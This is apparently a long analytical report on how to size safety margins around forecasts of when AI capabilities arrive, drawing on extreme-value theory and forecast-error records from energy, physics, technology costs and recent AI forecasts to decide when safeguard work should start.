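A planner could pool errors from forecasts about mathematics, programming, cybersecurity, biology and robotics. Dividing each error by its forecast horizon gives every error the same limit of 1 and prevents long forecasts from creating a heavy tail just because their errors are larger in months. Pooling five groups with eight excesses each would reduce the standard error of ξ from 0.35 to 0.16.

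This works only if the groups have the same tail shape and don't all err together. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair, the 40 excesses would provide only about as much information as eight independent ones if the estimate of ξ behaved like a simple average. Belzile and Davison point out that analysts usually ignore dependence between series when they choose thresholds, although joint methods could make use of it.

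Another option is to borrow a distribution from something outside AI, as *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) does for failures of AI systems. In its example, a warehouse uses an AI-driven robot to pick goods. Ordinary picking times come from data on robots without AI, but with a small probability the time comes instead from a generalized Pareto tail with positive ξ. Experts choose both that probability and ξ, and revise them as real data arrive. The method makes clear which data are missing, but until those data exist, the tail is based on expert opinion.

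### Tails of forecast errors in other fields

Some fields have enough past errors to test these methods. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021) forecasts how much electricity 14 regions of Great Britain would draw from the national grid, using five years of half-hourly data, or nearly 88,000 observations per region.

The standard method, which estimates each quantile directly from the data, failed in every region below the 1% level and above the 99% level. Generalized Pareto tails were reliable there. The best version kept ξ constant but let the scale change with expected demand, wind and sunshine. Grid operators buy reserve power to cover forecast errors, much as planners add months to a lead time. For a 0.01% risk of too little power, letting the scale change reduced the reserve needed for unexpectedly high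 demand by 25% compared with a fixed tail. It also required more reserve in about a fifth of the half-hour periods, when the forecast was less certain. A planner for AI could similarly use a larger scale when progress is speeding up, though estimating how the scale responds would require many more errors than anyone has.

Finance uses a related method to deal with drift. *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation* (2015) follows a 2000 paper by McNeil and Frey. The analyst first models how the volatility of returns changes from day to day, then fits a generalized Pareto tail to the remaining noise, which is closer to exchangeable than the original returns.

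Pasche and colleagues combined extreme-value theory with conformal prediction so that error limits stay finite even when there are too few past errors to set them by rank. They first tested the method on simulated heavy-tailed data with 1,000 to 10,000 past errors, using the largest 5% to fit the tail. The fitted quantile alone gave too little coverage with smaller samples and extreme targets. Using the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile worked in almost every case. But with only 50 errors to fit the tail and a target of one miss in 100,000, the most cautious way of computing that interval failed numerically in 85% of runs.

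If a planner with eight excesses estimates ξ at zero, an upper limit 1.645 standard errors higher is 0.58. With σ still at 6 months, following this advice would double the planner's 1% margin from 30 months to about five years.

The researchers then forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern. They set the limits using ten years of daily errors and tested them on 38 more years. At the strictest level, where limits should fail about 1.4 times in 38 years, ordinary conformal limits were infinite. The new limits were finite and met their target with every forecasting model. But the test left out everything after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution. AI planners can't do the same, because the years after a shift are the ones they are planning for.

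Project delays are more comparable to errors in forecast arrival dates. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) fitted a power law to the ratio of actual to planned duration for 962 information-technology projects. The exponent of 3.3 corresponds to ξ of about 0.43 in the usual convention, so projects that take at least four times as long as planned are about a fifth as common as those that take at least twice as long. The study couldn't reject the power law, but that doesn't confirm it. For construction projects, *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023) uses extreme-value theory to derive a delay distribution that also has a power-law tail.

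These are late errors, and nothing limits how late a project can be, so a positive ξ is possible. The result doesn't show how early an AI capability might arrive, but it is relevant to the planner's other question, when the safeguard will be ready, because a safeguard is also a project that can run late.

### Extreme-value theory and AI systems

The most developed use of extreme-value theory in AI safety predicts rare behavior, not arrival dates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how dangerous a model's worst answer will be across many thousands of queries when developers have tested only a few hundred. A query that seems harmless in one test may still have a small chance p of producing, for instance, instructions for making chlorine gas. The researchers measure p for each test query and convert it into a score:

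$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They assume that the tail of these scores is exponential (ξ = 0), so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of queries.

From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The tail method's predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 powers of ten on average, compared with 1.7 for the tail method. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method. A curve fitted to the bulk of the data therefore erred mostly in the unsafe direction, which is also the concern with arrival errors.

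Fixing ξ at zero makes ten scores usable. A planner could do the same with the eight excesses, which average 6 months, and Johnston's correction for a short list would then raise the 1% margin from 30 to 34 months. But Jones and colleagues could check their assumption against tens of thousands of further queries, whereas nobody can generate thousands of new arrival errors to see whether the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that forecasts based on ten scores are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

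Other research on AI tails doesn't address dates either. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) is a theoretical study of how losses behave when some property of a system passes a critical value and the damage jumps. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses generalized Pareto tails to train AI systems to avoid very large losses, and restricts ξ to an allowed range during training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a less safe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples without extrapolation. Planners can't do the same for forecast errors, because they have no equivalent way to make early arrivals more common.

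## Have skewed or heavy-tailed error models beaten the normal in other fields?

Some forecasters outside AI have decades of records, so researchers can fit error distributions to some of the results and test them on the rest. In a careful test on US energy projections, the normal distribution usually performed best. But the researchers scored each forecast over its whole range, whereas a safety margin depends only on the early tail.

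### Thirty years of US energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* projects prices, production and consumption years or decades ahead without giving probabilities. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues compared four ways to add probabilities to its projections of 18 quantities, such as the oil price and electricity sales. They built the distributions from the record up to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009.

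| Method | Where the spread comes from | Corrects for past bias | Quantities for which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, from errors | standard deviation of past errors | no | 9 |
| Centered list | past errors minus their median | no | 4 |
| Normal, from history | standard deviation of real changes over the same number of years | no | 3 |
| Raw list | past errors as they are | yes | 2 |

The raw list effectively moves each projection by the median past error. This made the projection less accurate for every quantity except coal production and household energy use, because the bias of one period often didn't continue into the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026), a master's thesis on the same agency's monthly forecasts, found that forecasts of US oil production a year ahead were 8.7% too high on average until July 2008 and 3.1% too low afterwards. Correcting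 the later forecasts for the earlier bias would have turned a 3% underestimate into one of about 11%. AI planners who shift their dates to allow for past early arrivals could likewise make their forecasts less accurate if the pace of progress changes again.

Some of the winning distributions were normal only on a logarithmic scale. For the seven price series, Kaack and colleagues measured the error as the logarithm of the forecast price divided by the actual price. Five years ahead, the standard deviation for oil was 0.577, which is a factor of about 1.8. Around a projection of $50, the one-standard-deviation range runs from $28 to $89, so the distribution is skewed in dollars.

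The test compared normal distributions with lists of past errors and included no heavy-tailed distributions. Such a list gives no probability to anything worse than the worst error so far. Kaack and colleagues point out that a normal distribution has longer tails than such a list but might still underestimate extreme events. Their result is a good reason to prefer a normal distribution to a short list of raw errors, but it doesn't show whether Student's t would have done better.

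Agovic applied the same four methods to 17 quantities, with forecasts up to 24 months ahead. The lists of past errors generally beat the normal distributions, particularly for volatile prices, where the normal distributions underestimated the chance of extreme spikes. The lists may have done better because they drew on more data, with 245 monthly reports on the oil price compared with about 30 annual outlooks. The scoring may also have favored them. The past errors and the scores both cover August 2004 to December 2023, and if the same errors were used to make the lists and to score them, the lists had an unfair advantage.

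### A score that barely notices the tail

Both studies used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the result is no greater than z, and let x be the actual result. The score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge x\}\right)^2 dz$$

The second term is 0 below the result and 1 from the result upward. A lower score is better, and a forecaster can't improve the expected score by misstating the probabilities. If the true distribution is G, a forecaster who states F instead adds an average penalty of

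$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - G(z)\right)^2 dz$$

Squaring the errors gives little weight to mistakes about small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a capability will arrive by a certain month, and the true chance is 5%. That month adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the penalty. A forecast of 40% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, about six times as much. Yet a planner who relied on the 1% forecast would be late five times as often as intended, while the error in the 40% forecast would hardly affect the safety margin.

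A better test for a margin is *quantile loss*. For an arrival error E, a margin m and an intended miss probability α, it is

$$L = \max\left\{(1-\alpha)(E - m),\; \alpha(m - E)\right\}$$

With α at 5%, the loss is 0.95 for each month without protection and 0.05 for each month a finished safeguard sits idle. Lengthening the margin by a month reduces the loss by 0.95 if the capability would have come first and adds 0.05 otherwise. The expected reduction equals the expected increase when the chance of being late is 5%, so the margin with the lowest expected loss is the 95% quantile.

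The table shows how three margins perform on the ten invented errors from the first section, which range from −5 to 23 months. The 13.2-month margin is the symmetric one, and the 16.2-month margin also includes the bias.

| Margin | Loss from the 23-month error | Loss from the other nine | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 months | 9.3 | 5.6 | 1.49 |
| 16.2 months | 6.5 | 6.9 | 1.34 |
| 23 months | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

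The longest margin ranks first, but only because of one error. Without that error, the ranking reverses and the 13.2-month margin is best. Quantile loss is the right measure, but it needs enough data to include some extreme errors.

The CRPS is twice the average of the quantile losses at every level from 0% to 100%. For a correct normal forecast, the levels above 95% contribute 1% of the expected score, so a method could get the best CRPS and still give poor 5% margins. Even quantile loss couldn't have settled the question for US energy, because Kaack and colleagues had only 5 to 11 test results for each quantity at each of the forecast lengths they used for the ranking. In so few results, a correct 5% margin would usually not have failed.

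### Extreme errors in energy and physics

Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) reached a different conclusion when they looked directly at extreme errors. In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, they analyzed forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. They found that the normal distribution did not give the right frequency for results far from the average. Triangular distributions did even worse, since they assign zero probability beyond their end points. But Kaack and colleagues note that the earlier researchers never checked whether their own forecast ranges contained the right share of results. Kaack and colleagues tested whole distributions, but with a score that gives the tail little weight.

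The largest errors in the *Annual Energy Outlook*'s projections of 17 energy and economic quantities for 1985 to 2014 also clustered in time. If the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of errors count as extreme, every extreme overestimate for ten of the quantities was for a year between 2005 and 2014, a period that included the financial crisis. This would have had less than a 0.5% chance of happening if extreme errors had been equally likely throughout, even allowing for links between the quantities. A planner fitting any curve to only the first 20 years of errors would have had none of these overestimates in the data.

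Physics offers a cleaner test because later measurements can be much more accurate than earlier ones. Researchers can take an old value A with a stated uncertainty Δ, compare it with a newer value a, and calculate

$$x = \frac{a - A}{\Delta}$$

If the old uncertainties are right and the errors are normal, an error should exceed 3 standard deviations in either direction about 0.3% of the time. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) reports that the chance of a large error instead follows an exponential curve, which falls much more slowly than a normal one. The same kind of curve describes large errors in national population projections and in energy projections.

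Overconfidence can produce such a tail even when each measurement has normal errors, just as rare breaks in a trend can. If one in ten stated uncertainties is a third of the correct size and the rest are right, x will be beyond 3 about 3.4% of the time, or 13 times as often as if all were right.

The choice of tail can change a risk estimate considerably. In *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, Shlyakhter and Kammen ask how likely a sea-level rise of 150 cm is if calculations predict 33 ± 32 cm. If 32 cm is one standard deviation, a normal distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 8,000. A symmetric distribution with exponential tails and the same standard deviation gives about 1 in 350.

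### Student's t from short records

A forecaster may need a heavy-tailed distribution even if progress itself has no heavy tails. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n. The shocks are normal with standard deviation K, and they accumulate, so a bad year isn't made up later. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends that trend τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

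$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a five-year forecast, but the trend error accounts for 80% of the variance for a 20-year forecast.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. As with a short list of past errors, dividing by an estimated standard deviation replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For five changes, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.13 at the 5% level and from 2.33 to 3.75 at the 1% level. This heavy tail comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about K and gets thinner as the record grows.

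Suppose AI performance has grown by an average of two doublings a year over five years, and the yearly changes have a standard deviation of half a doubling. A capability is six doublings away, so the forecast is three years. The table gives margins based on the chance that performance is past the threshold when the safeguard is ready.

| Miss probability | Normal, treating the estimates as exact | Student's t, five yearly changes |
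|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6 months | 11.0 months |
| 1% | 10.2 months | 16.5 months |

Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Starting from different past years, they used the previous six years of costs (five yearly changes) to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To pool the errors, they divided each one by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the scaled errors all follow the same Student's t distribution, whatever the technology or forecast length.

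The simple version failed because it predicted average squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond then let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With a carry-over of 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance of long forecasts, the pooled errors fitted the t distribution. About one in five data sets simulated from the model, with the same number of technologies and years, fitted worse than the real one. But they had chosen 0.63 to match the size of the errors. The average carry-over estimated from the individual technologies was about 0.25, and the model failed the test with that value.

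Farmer and Lafond found little sign that the shocks themselves had heavy tails. Some trends broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. They probably made technology look more predictable than it was by dropping 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster partway through those records wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

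Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so their costs were no easier to predict. For computer memory chips, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.45 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a typical shock equaled about 10 months of progress. If AI follows this pattern, a faster trend will bring dates forward, but it won't shrink the errors in months as much as the speed alone would suggest.

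### Forecasting from production instead of time

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested whether forecasting from the cause of progress instead of the date reduces the errors on 51 of the same technologies. They used an *experience curve*, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. This method did only slightly better than a simple time trend, even though the researchers gave it the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

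Total production usually grew at a steady rate, so forecasting from production was almost the same as forecasting from time. Experience curves, which forecast from production, could be more useful if production suddenly sped up or slowed down. Similarly, forecasting AI from computing power should help most when spending on computing departs from its trend, but the planner would then also need to forecast that spending.

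Lafond and colleagues also found that Student's t is only a rough approximation for very short records. They used a carry-over of 0.19, but other ways of estimating it gave different values depending on the length of the record and the forecast. Their data came from published experience curves, which probably overrepresent technologies with clear improvement. The general form of the model therefore has better support than any exact multiplier.

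### The two-piece normal in inflation charts

Central banks have a simple way to state skew. The Bank of England and Sweden's central bank adopted the *two-piece normal distribution* in the 1990s for their inflation fan charts, in which shaded bands widen as the forecast goes further into the future. It joins half of one bell curve to half of another at the most likely value, with a different spread on each side. For arrival errors with their peak at c and spreads σ₁ on the late side and σ₂ on the early side, the chance that the error exceeds a margin m above c is

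$$P(E > m) = \frac{2\sigma_2}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}\, P\left(Z > \frac{m - c}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. If c is zero, σ₁ is 8 months and σ₂ is 16, two-thirds of capabilities come early. The margin needed is 28.5 months for a 5% risk and 38.9 months for a 1% risk.

The standard deviation of this distribution is 12.3 months, so a symmetric margin intended to fail 5% of the time would be 20.2 months, but it would actually fail 14% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from bias. Because one side of the distribution is wider, capabilities arrive 6.4 months early on average, and adding that to the margin reduces the failure rate to 6.4%. Planners who state a skew this way therefore have to say whether their forecast date is the most likely date, the median or the average.

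The two-piece normal is easy to explain because a committee can discuss the risk on each side separately. But its tails are still normal, so it can't represent rare, very large errors. Its skew is also hard to check. Distinguishing a two-thirds chance of early arrival from an even chance by two standard errors takes about 36 independent results. A central bank that publishes a two-year forecast every quarter makes 36 forecasts in nine years, but neighboring forecasts cover mostly the same events. It would need 72 years to collect 36 forecasts that don't overlap. The bank may also change the stated skew from one forecast to the next, which makes checking harder.

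### Applying these results to AI dates

The correction for a short record carries over to AI most easily, because a trend estimated from five yearly changes is uncertain for language models as well as for plastics. It requires a measure that keeps the same meaning from year to year, and METR's doesn't fully do so because its test tasks change. The correction also assumes that the underlying trend stays the same, so it can't cover an acceleration that begins after the forecast.

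AI forecasts have too short a record for anyone to choose between error distributions by their past performance. Kaack and colleagues had a much longer record, about 30 annual outlooks from one agency, and still warn that their results may not apply to future data. Few AI forecasters have predicted the same quantity in the same way every year. A planner could pool errors across AI benchmarks, but benchmark scores are probably much more closely linked than the costs of transistors and beer, because one new model can raise most of them at once.

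## How large a margin does the AI record support?

The AI record is too short to establish which error distribution is right, but we can use it to see how much the choice matters. For a capability forecast three years ahead, a planner who wants a 5% miss probability can calculate margins from about 21 months to more than four years, depending on the method and which errors are included. Because only 36 months are available, many of these margins would require the planner to start immediately.

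### Thirteen errors on one scale

The dated AI forecasts compared earlier looked ahead by anything from one year to 30, so their errors in months aren't comparable. Dividing each error by its forecast horizon puts them on one scale. A value of 0.5 means that the capability took half as long as forecast, and −0.5 means that it took half as long again. Where the record gives only a limit, the calculation uses the limit, and where it gives a range, the midpoint. From earliest to latest, the 13 errors are:

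0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.80, 0.79, 0.70, 0.65, 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, −0.25, −0.70

The first forecast is the experts' 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and the last is Elon Musk's prediction of AI more intelligent than any single human. On average, capabilities came early by 0.45 of the forecast period, with a standard deviation of 0.52. For a three-year forecast, that means 16 months early on average, with a standard deviation of 19 months.

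| Method | 5% margin as a share of the horizon | Margin for a three-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, centered on zero | 0.86 | 31 months |
| Normal, with the bias included | 1.31 | 47 months |
| Normal prediction limit for 13 errors | 1.42 | 51 months |
| Largest past error (7% risk, not 5%) | 0.98 | 35 months |
| Generalized Pareto, ending at the calendar limit | 0.98 | 35 months |

Two of these margins exceed the calendar limit of 36 months. Fitting the normal distribution to the logarithms of the ratios between forecast and actual waiting times keeps the margin below the limit, at 35 months. The largest past error can't provide a 5% margin, because the lowest probability that 13 errors can support is 1 in 14, or about 7%.

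The generalized Pareto fit isn't usable, even though the figure it gives looks reasonable. Only seven errors exceed the threshold of 0.6, about a third of the suggested minimum number. If the curve has to end at 1 and match their average excess of 0.22, the shape parameter ξ is −1.26. When ξ is below −1, errors become more common as they approach the limit, so the most likely very early arrival would come almost immediately after the forecast. This pattern reflects how people noticed and collected these cases more than how AI develops.

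Censoring inflates all five margins, so they need checking against forecasts from a list fixed in advance. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a typical milestone a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within ten, and the results so far are consistent with ranges of that width. A lognormal curve fitted to those two answers gives a 5% chance of arrival within 41% of the median forecast time. For a median forecast of three years, that implies a margin of 21 months, which is 10 months less than the smallest margin in the table.

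### When errors share a cause

The 13 errors come from seven sources: the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey, the researchers' survey of December 2024, the biology survey, the expert panel, *AI 2027* and Musk. Each group of forecasters made its predictions at about the same time with the same information. Averaging the errors within each source gives seven values, with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.63.

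Excluding the expert panel lowers the bias, because several of the early errors came from it. But the margins for a three-year forecast rise to 37 months for a normal distribution centered on zero, 50 months with the bias included, and 59 months for the prediction limit, which allows for the smaller sample. Using the largest value would give a 34-month margin, with a 13% risk instead of 7%.

Even seven may be too high a count of separate cases, because all 13 forecasts were open during 2025, when AI was improving faster than the older trend. Todd blames that change for many of the misses. If the whole record counts as one case of progress speeding up, we can't calculate a standard deviation, and a margin equal to the one past error has an even chance of being too small. The record would then show that a large early error can happen, but not how often to expect one.

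### Forecasts made in 2026

Past errors are less relevant if forecasters have since adjusted to the faster pace. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provided a quick test of this in a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. It asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest measured time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

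On May 8, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected the time horizon to grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over eight months, but it grew by a factor of 2.1 in 18 days. Measured in doublings, that is 89% of the expected growth in 7% of the time. Some of the surprise was about existing capabilities rather than future growth, though, because Todd dates the 3-hour level to April, and a model that could reach it may already have existed when the survey opened.

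The panel's longer forecasts implied even slower progress. The median forecast for 8-hour tasks at 80% success was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' median implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, even if 2030 means January. METR's original trend, which measured 50% success, had a doubling time of seven months, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling about every 3.6 months. Some experts may expect progress to stall, but the median expert forecast was slower than both trends.

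Forecasters who follow AI more closely have also repeatedly moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project predicts the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the three forecasters had assumed. By August, his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

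The November update concerned a later milestone, an AI researcher good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model in August, a speedup this large by November had less than a 4% chance.

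Revisions like these can reveal a bias before the capability arrives. Forecasters who use all their evidence should be about equally likely to move a date earlier or later, because if they could predict the direction of a revision, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo's three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, which suggests underreaction to evidence. But three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, and the group had moved its dates later in 2025.

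Revising a forecast doesn't always make it more accurate. Mowshowitz reports that ryan_greenblatt, after finding no very large jump in 2025, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Other recent forecasts did well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* examined when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. The institute's own trend line pointed to November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028, according to Longterm Wiki. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the institute announced probable parity with skilled forecasters in July 2026. If that counts as the same milestone, the projected date was four months too late, and the actual date fell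 well within the range. Parity here means that the data show no detectable difference between AI and skilled forecasters, and a difference is harder to detect with less data.

Results from the 2022 tournament also support extrapolating recent trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found that neither individual forecasters nor their combined forecasts did better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. That result covers all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI.

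The AI Digest survey shows how quickly new information can remove a bias. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, AI had passed the median FrontierMath forecast made before the o3 announcement, a year ahead of its target date, while forecasts made only weeks later were close to the result.

People who expect very fast progress can overestimate it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of its staff had their worst results on RE-Bench and a third on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they predicted too much progress. All three still ranked in the top 41 of 413 participants. The survey's 2026 edition closed in January, and nobody can score it fully until the year is over.

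### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest reason to think that forecasts are still too late is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

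If progress is g times as fast as before, a capability forecast to arrive in 36 months arrives in 36/g months. The next table applies METR's estimates to such a forecast.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the old one | Actual wait | Arrival error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 | 33 months | +3 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 26 months | +10 months |
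| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 24 months | +12 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 19 months | +17 months |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 13 months | +23 months |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The distinction matters to a government because its deadline depends on the fastest developer, not the average.

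METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors contributed to the increase in late 2025. Redactions in METR's report prevent the public from checking this attribution. METR also lists reasons the true acceleration could be smaller, such as an unusually slow earlier period. Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy to measure further gains well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the ability to handle messy real-world tasks may not be arriving as fast.

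A forecast that assumes the doubled pace will hold steady could still be too late if AI speeds up researchers by a growing amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's guess is about ten times. Anthropic staff estimate about 12 times, though people tend to overstate how much a tool helps them.

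### Should planners add the past bias?

Some of this evidence favors adding the average past error to every margin. After a year of surprises, the expert panel still made a forecast that was nearly overtaken within weeks, and the AI Futures Project's August model assigned a low probability to the acceleration that METR reported in November. These cases suggest that forecasters adjust too slowly, so their next forecasts will probably be too late as well.

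The evidence for trusting revised forecasts includes Todd, whose predictions improved after he corrected two specific mistakes, and the participants who answered after o3. In addition, correcting US energy projections for past bias usually made them worse. The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July. A planner who had corrected the scenario's dates in February would have moved them later, just before METR's evidence of acceleration appeared.

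Adding the bias risks correcting for it twice. Suppose a capability was three years away at the old pace. A forecaster who accepts METR's main estimate will now say 19 months, which already removes the 17-month bias. Subtracting another 17 months would put the expected arrival two months from now. If the pace then fell back to 1.4 times the old one, the capability would take 26 months, and the doubly corrected date would be two years too early.

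Which position is right depends on the pace the forecast assumes, which a planner can often work out. The panel's date of 2030 for 8-hour tasks implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, so it clearly needs correcting. AI would reach 8-hour tasks around September 2027 at a doubling time of seven months, and around January 2027 at 3.6 months. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues already include METR's estimate, so a planner who added the acceleration again would count the same evidence twice.

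Recalculating an outdated forecast at the current pace therefore makes more sense than adding an average error to every forecast. The recalculated date still needs a margin of at least 6 months, because if the pace is 2.8 times the old one instead of 1.9, the capability will arrive after 13 months instead of 19. That margin covers uncertainty about the pace so far, but not further acceleration or a mistake about how much progress the capability requires.

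### What the costs imply about the miss probability

All these calculations use a 5% miss probability, which has to come from somewhere. It can come from comparing the cost of being late with the cost of being early. Let a be the cost of each month without protection and b the cost of each month that a finished safeguard sits idle. As with quantile loss, the best margin is the one at which the expected saving from one more month equals its expected cost:

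$$a\,P(E > m) = b\,[1 - P(E > m)], \qquad P(E > m) = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

The planner needs the quantile a/(a + b), where a is the loss from being a month late and b is the loss from being a month early. If a is 19 times b, the quantile is 95% and the probability of being late is 5%. If a and b are equal, the planner should aim for the median date and needs no margin beyond correcting the forecast.

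Under this rule, if forecast errors are normal and unbiased, a margin of one standard deviation suits a planner who thinks being a month late is about 5 times as bad as being a month early, and a margin of two suits one who thinks it is about 43 times as bad.

The survey of biology experts provides a rough example. The experts estimated that if AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus, the safeguards in the survey would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 1.25% to 0.4%. That is about 0.07 percentage points for each month the safeguards are in place, so each month without them would mean at least 71 more deaths on average.

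If a government values each life at $10 million, that is about $710 million a month. A 5% miss probability would then be right if having the safeguards in place early cost $37 million a month, and 1% if it cost $7 million. The experts' figures are guesses and the dollar values are assumptions, but someone who prefers a larger miss probability has to believe that being early costs more, or being late costs less, than assumed here. The cost of being early should also include work that developers redo because they misjudged what the safeguard needed to do.

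Suppose this capability is forecast to arrive in three years and the safeguards take 12 months to build. The next table uses the curve from the 2016 survey, which gave the smallest of the margins above.

| Cost of a month late compared with a month early | Miss probability | Margin | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 months | in 24 months |
| 9 times | 10% | 18 months | in 6 months |
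| 19 times | 5% | 21 months | in 3 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 26 months | 2 months ago |

Changing the ratio from 9 to 99 moves the starting date by only six months, because nobody can start before today. The rule assumes that harm grows in proportion to the delay. If a single month's exposure could let a dangerous model spread too widely to be recalled, the first month of delay does far more harm than later ones, and the planner should choose a smaller miss probability.

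### When the answer is to start now

Work should start immediately if the building time L and the margin m together are at least as long as the forecast horizon H:

$$L + m \ge H$$

For a 5% miss probability, H − m is the time until the capability has a 5% chance of having arrived. The condition for starting now is therefore met if the safeguard would take at least that long to build.

The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project allow a comparison with the 2016 survey. Kokotajlo's 10% date for the automated coder was 5 months away and the median 15 months. Lifland's were 10 and 41 months away, and Halstead's 5 and 29. Extending each forecast to 5% with a lognormal curve gives the following:

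| Source of the range | Time until a 5% chance, as a share of the horizon | Margin for a three-year forecast | Start a 12-month safeguard now if the forecast date is within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey of AI researchers | 41% | 21 months | 2.4 years |
| Kokotajlo | 24% | 27 months | 4.1 years |
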